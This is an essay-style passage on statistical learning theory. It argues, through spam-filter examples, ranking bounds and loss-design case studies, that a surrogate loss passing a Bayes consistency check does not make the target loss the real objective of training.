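Suppose a filter passes every check, so that its surrogate is calibrated, its model class contains the ideal scores, the sample is large, and training gets close to the minimum. Its error rate is then close to the lowest possible. The original inference went beyond this result to the claim that avoiding errors was the real objective of training.

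The theorems come from published work, but whether passing the check makes the target the real objective is a philosophical question. Any argument about it without a named source is an inference from the definitions.

### Consistency runs in one direction

Bayes consistency guarantees that minimizing the surrogate risk also minimizes the target risk, but not the reverse, so a surrogate that passes the check can still be a different objective from the target. Suppose a message is spam with probability 0.7. With a score of 0.01, the classifier labels it spam and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest possible error rate. But the logistic risk at that score is 0.691, and its minimum, at a score of 0.847, is 0.611. About 98% of the possible reduction in logistic risk from a score of zero remains. Gradient descent on the logistic risk therefore keeps raising the score, even though the error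 rate for this message can't improve.

Someone who thinks the target is the real objective can reply that nobody claimed the surrogate and the target are identical. A person who drives to the station to catch a train aims both to reach the station and to catch the train, but catching the train is the real aim. Low surrogate risk could be a means to a low error rate in the same way.

That reply is fair, and it limits the asymmetry argument to the claim of identity. But we recognize an end partly by what happens when the means stops serving it. If the road is closed, the traveller takes another route. On the four points with a linear score, gradient descent keeps lowering the logistic risk even though this leads to a model that is wrong on 90% of the data. Its updates don't depend on the error rate, so if lowering the risk is a means to an end, that end must lie outside gradient descent, such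 as in the aims of the people who run the training.

### One loss and many targets

A message that is spam with probability 0.3 has a best logistic score of −0.847. To make as few errors as possible, we label it "not spam", because the score is negative. But suppose missing spam is four times as harmful as deleting a wanted message, perhaps because much of the spam is fraudulent. Letting the message through then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and deleting it has an expected harm of 0.7. We should therefore delete every message that is more than 20% likely to be spam, by moving the cutoff from 0 to −ln 4 ≈ −1.39. This message's score is above the new cutoff, so we delete it.

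The logistic loss is consistent for both targets. If consistency made a target the real objective, this training run would have two real objectives that require opposite decisions on the same message.

The logistic and exponential losses pass the check for many more than two targets. Once we convert the score to a predicted probability $\hat\eta$, both losses are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimizes expected loss. By Reid and Williamson's result, they are therefore calibrated at every threshold. Each threshold between 0 and 1 is the right one for some ratio of misclassification costs, and any two thresholds lead to different classifications of the messages whose probability lies between them.

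If deleting a wanted message has cost $c$ and missing spam has cost $1-c$, the lowest logistic risk is an integral of the lowest expected costs over all thresholds $c$, with weight $1/(c(1-c))$, as we saw with learned representations. The error rate corresponds to $c = 1/2$, where the weight is lowest, and a single threshold contributes nothing to an integral. It is therefore hard to see why the error rate should be the real objective and the expected costs at other thresholds by-products.

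The squared error has a similar form with equal weights. *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2013) uses the fact that if predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, their squared error is twice the average cost over $c$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, with the best threshold used for each $c$.

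### The same scores for ranking

The scores can also be used for targets that involve no threshold, such as sorting messages by how suspicious they are. The ranking error is then the chance that a random spam message gets a lower score than a random wanted one, with ties counting half. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) shows that ordinary logistic training also reduces this error, even though it never compares two messages.

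The proof has two main parts. First, the excess ranking error is at most the average of $|\hat\eta(X) - \eta(X)|$ divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of spam. Second, the logistic loss is *strongly proper*, so a wrong probability always costs a minimum amount. Its excess risk at an input is at least $2(\hat\eta - \eta)^2$. Combining the two with Jensen's inequality gives

$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{R_S(f) - R_S^*}.$$

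With an excess logistic risk of 0.01, this bound allows 28 percentage points of excess ranking error if half the messages are spam, and 79 points if a tenth are. The bound is weak at that level, but it goes to zero as the excess logistic risk does, so the logistic loss is also consistent for ranking. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) also relates ranking error to the ordinary logistic and exponential losses, for items that can have several labels.

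These further targets can conflict with each other before training reaches the minimum. Pu and colleagues compare metrics without a surrogate. They find that a classifier with the lowest possible error rate can still rank badly, because the error rate ignores the order of messages on the same side of the cutoff. They also find that NDCG and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is one minus the ranking error, have the same ideal rankings when each item is either relevant or not. But if a list of 1,000 documents contains one relevant document and a model ranks it second, AUC falls 0.1 percentage points below its maximum while NDCG falls 37 points. Pu and colleagues set such cases aside as extreme, but their worst-case factor for converting a loss of AUC into a loss of NDCG still grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. The factor in the other direction grows only like a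 power of the logarithm of the length.

In an experiment on film recommendations, a loss that compares pairs of films had the highest AUC, 0.9212 against 0.9207 for a loss on whole lists, but this difference is too small to mean much. The list loss had the higher NDCG for the top ten films, 0.243 against 0.235. The ordinary logistic loss came last on both metrics, although sorting by the true probabilities would be ideal for both.

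Pu and colleagues also claim that an ideal ranking always has the lowest error rate, but this is only true with a suitable threshold. If we halve every true probability, the order stays the same, but a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 flags nothing. Narasimhan and Agarwal prove a weaker version of the claim, where we choose the threshold using the distribution or a further sample. For any cost $c$, the excess cost is then at most $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$ times the square root of the excess ranking error, plus a finite-sample term if we choose the threshold from a sample.

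### Whether the decision rule can pick out one target

The hinge loss is a harder case for the many-targets argument. Its ideal scores only show which label is more probable, so it isn't consistent for unequal misclassification costs. One could argue that, at least for this loss, the error rate is the real objective.

Calibration for a general target lets us choose any decoding rule. Someone who wants wrong labels for testing another program can train a filter with the hinge loss and reverse every prediction. As the hinge risk approaches its minimum, the reversed filter's error rate approaches its maximum. With this decoding rule, the hinge loss is therefore consistent for maximizing errors. If passing the consistency check made a target the real objective, maximizing errors would also be the real objective of the same training run.

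Fixing the decoding rule in advance and counting it as part of the objective would pick out a target, but the rule's cutoff plays no part in training. With a logistic score, a cutoff at 0 would make the error rate the objective, and a cutoff at −1.39 would make it the cost-weighted loss. If an administrator moved the cutoff a year later, the objective of the finished training run would have to change retroactively. It makes more sense to say that the administrator has put the same scores to a new use.

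### Two surrogates for one target

We can also hold the target fixed and vary the surrogate. Reid and Williamson defined precisely what makes a surrogate best for a given target and showed that two convex surrogates can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better in every case.

For example, suppose a training procedure selects one of two models, and the data consist of ten equally likely inputs with fixed labels. Model D classifies all ten correctly, eight with margin 5 and two with margin 0.1. Model E classifies nine correctly with margin 1 and one incorrectly with margin −0.1.

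| Model | Error rate | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| E | 10% | 0.110 | 0.356 |

The logistic loss selects D, the better model, and the hinge loss selects E. For the filter that had to make the same decision for two kinds of messages, the hinge loss selected the better rule. Both losses are calibrated for the error rate, so describing both training runs as minimizing errors doesn't explain why they select different models with unlimited data and exact minimization. To explain that, we have to name the surrogate that each run minimizes.

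### Intending a target and choosing the wrong loss

Consistency isn't necessary for a target to be someone's objective either. Suppose a designer wants few errors but trains with the kinked loss that Bartlett and colleagues showed isn't calibrated. We call that choice of loss a mistake because the designer still wants few errors and the loss serves that aim badly. If failing the check meant the designer had a different aim, we couldn't call the choice a mistake.

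The same reasoning applies to the inconsistent surrogates for disagreement discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues criticized them for failing to maximize the discrepancy, which is a flaw only if the aim was to maximize it.

A designer can have good reasons to choose a loss that fails the check. In *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007) separate the loss that measures the quality of a prediction from the loss that defines an estimator. They simulated 10,000 samples of 20 observations from an exponential distribution, aiming to predict a new observation with a small absolute error. The direct method minimizes the total absolute error on the sample, which gives the sample median. The indirect method, which fits an exponential distribution by maximum likelihood and uses its median, did better in 6,098 of the samples.

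The indirect method, which fits an exponential distribution and predicts its median, isn't consistent for absolute error over all distributions. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5, but the method predicts about 0.35, the median of an exponential distribution with mean 0.5. More data wouldn't help. Hennig and Kutlukaya also note that this method can predict badly when the distribution isn't exponential. Yet absolute error was the aim throughout, and if the exponential model is right, the likelihood is a good way to pursue it.

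They also reject a view they had met in private communication, that the negative log-likelihood is a model's "true" loss. They think this confuses two uses of a loss. The likelihood defines an estimator, and how good that estimator is depends on a loss we choose separately. Cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood, so on their account, using it to fit a model doesn't make it the measure of success.

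### What training would achieve under ideal conditions

The best defence of the inference defines a process's objective as what it would achieve without obstacles. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal even when an open window keeps the room at 17. Similarly, a filter with too little data or too few parameters may make many errors, but we can say it falls short of its objective rather than having a different one.

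This defence fits Bayes consistency well because the definition covers every distribution, so the low error rate in the limit isn't an accident of one dataset. It also answers two of the earlier objections. The asymmetry is harmless because the defence doesn't require the two losses to be identical. The defence also lets us say that the designer with the kinked loss wanted one thing but built a process with another objective.

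The claim that a passed check makes the target the real objective is harder to defend when one loss passes for many targets. Under ideal conditions, logistic training leads to the true probabilities, so it achieves the lowest error rate, the lowest cost at every threshold, the best ranking and the lowest squared error all at once. The claim would make every one of these an objective, including pairs that call for opposite decisions.

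To get a single answer, we could keep only the strongest description of what the process achieves and treat the rest as consequences. We can derive the decisions for every weighting of errors from the true probabilities, but we can't recover the probabilities from the decisions for one weighting. For the logistic loss, the strongest description is therefore "predicts the true probabilities" or "has the lowest logistic risk", and for the hinge loss it is "has the lowest hinge risk". This gives a definite answer, but the answer is the surrogate or something very close to it, and the original inference works only if the answer is the target.

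We also have to decide which obstacles to remove. On the four points, unlimited data and exact minimization aren't enough, so we have to replace the linear model with an unrestricted one. But an engineer may have chosen the linear model to keep the filter fast or easy to inspect. Removing that restriction creates a different process, and it isn't obvious that we can infer the original's objective from what the new one would achieve.

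### Which loss decides when the two conflict

Consistency doesn't settle which loss is the real objective, so we need another criterion. The simplest is which loss supplies the gradient, and in ordinary training that is always the surrogate. Changing the surrogate changes nearly all the trained weights, but renaming the target has no effect on them if the surrogate stays the same.

This reason explains the updates well but covers only part of a training procedure. For example, Wu and colleagues showed that early stopping roughly minimizes the surrogate plus a penalty on large weights, and someone has to decide when to stop. In the CIFAR-10 run that Soudry and colleagues reported, selecting checkpoints by validation loss would keep the network from epoch 50, while selecting by validation error would keep the one from epoch 4,000.

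Suppose both teams had used this same run, with the same loss and gradients. They would differ only in what they do when the two measures disagree. It seems natural to say that the second team's procedure has a low error rate as its objective and the first team's doesn't. Both used a consistent surrogate, so consistency can't explain why the error rate is an objective for only one of them.

Another advantage of looking at conflicts is that we can check which objective takes priority. We can find out how a team chose its checkpoints and thresholds, and whether it would accept a higher surrogate loss for fewer errors. The answer may still differ between parts of the work, because every update follows the surrogate, while the team often goes by the target when it picks a checkpoint or replaces the loss.

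A target that only enters at these later points may have little influence. When we pick a checkpoint, we can only choose among models that the surrogate's gradient has already produced. On the four points, gradient descent on the logistic loss with small steps, starting from a weight of zero, moves the weight in the wrong direction from the first step. Every later checkpoint is wrong on 90% of the data, so selecting by error rate can't help. A team that wanted few errors would have to change the features or the loss, or reverse the predictions, which brings the error down to 10%. If the team did none of these, we would have little reason to call the error rate its objective, even if its documentation did.

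### Objectives that people revise

The other obvious way to identify the real objective is by what the designer intends. This works well when a loss is badly chosen, but the target loss may not capture the intention either. Hennig and Kutlukaya describe choosing a loss as translating an informal aim into mathematics. They argue that we can't make this choice by solving a formal decision problem, because we would need another loss to define that problem.

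The example comes from a confidential business study, retold as a story about a restaurant chain that wanted to predict the turnover of new branches. On data from 154 existing branches, one of five regression methods came first under squared error and another under absolute error. Neither loss fitted the company's situation well. If a prediction was hugely wrong, the managers could react within months, for example by changing the staff or closing the branch, so the exact size of the error mattered little.

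Hennig and Kutlukaya therefore used the squared relative error up to a limit and a constant loss beyond it, where predictions were "essentially useless". The company first set the limit at 10% of the true turnover, and no method gave useful predictions for more than 49 of the 154 branches. When the company raised the limit to 20%, the methods gave useful predictions for between 75 and 86 branches. The method that had ranked fourth of five under the first limit now ranked first.

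Hennig and Kutlukaya mention the possibility that the company had a true loss in mind all along and failed to communicate it, but they add that people change their judgement when they learn something new, often in ways nobody could have predicted formally. They also warn against changing a loss after seeing the results unless there is an urgent reason, because this can cause statistical problems that aren't fully understood.

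In this example a further aim overrode the target, just as a target overrides a surrogate that turns out to be inconsistent with it. The same could happen to the error rate of a spam filter. People want a filter so that they can read their mail without missing anything important, and they might stop using the error rate as a measure if it led to a filter they disliked. Even if a theorem connects the surrogate to the error rate, no theorem can connect the error rate to an aim that nobody has stated mathematically.

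*Choice of Metrics*, a post on a machine-learning blog, argues that the best measure of success is the loss the world imposes, but notes that using it is sometimes infeasible. The correct loss may be unknown, or the prediction may enter a complicated process that gives too little feedback to show its effect. In such cases, even a careful designer can't state the intended target exactly, and a consistency check can only cover the approximation the designer wrote down.

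### When the probabilities are what people want

*Choice of Metrics* gives a further reason: another system may rely on the predicted value having a particular meaning. Suppose the spam filter passes its probability to a second program, which combines it with the sender's history to make a decision. The filter's own error rate then hardly matters, and a proper loss on the probabilities is a reasonable target. If we both train and evaluate the filter with the logistic loss, there is no surrogate.

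This reverses some of the earlier judgements. In the CIFAR-10 run, someone who wants few errors can tolerate the higher validation loss at epoch 4,000, but epoch 50 is better for someone who wants probabilities, unless temperature scaling can correct the later network's probabilities. The hinge loss is also unsuitable for that purpose, because its ideal scores don't contain probabilities. Narasimhan and Agarwal show that fitting an increasing function to a further sample can turn a good ranking into good probabilities, so a model trained only for ranking can still be useful.

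Even if the goal is to predict the true probabilities, more than one loss still fits it. Besides the squared error, Agarwal discusses the *spherical loss*, which is $1 - \hat\eta/\sqrt{\hat\eta^2 + (1-\hat\eta)^2}$ when the label is positive, with $\hat\eta$ and $1-\hat\eta$ swapped when it is negative. Both losses are bounded, and the excess risk of each goes to zero exactly when the average error in the predicted probabilities does. Each is therefore consistent for the other, so the objection from asymmetry doesn't apply to this pair.

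Squared error and spherical loss can still rank models differently. Suppose each message in one half has a 0.5 probability of being spam, and the rest are certainly spam. Model F predicts 0.6 for the first half and 1 for the second. Model G predicts 0.5 for the first half and 0.88 for the second. F has the lower excess squared error (0.0050 against 0.0072), but G has the lower excess spherical loss (0.0046 against 0.0069). Which model is better depends on whether an error of 0.10 on the uncertain messages is worse than an error of 0.12 on the certain ones, and that depends on how the second program uses the predictions.
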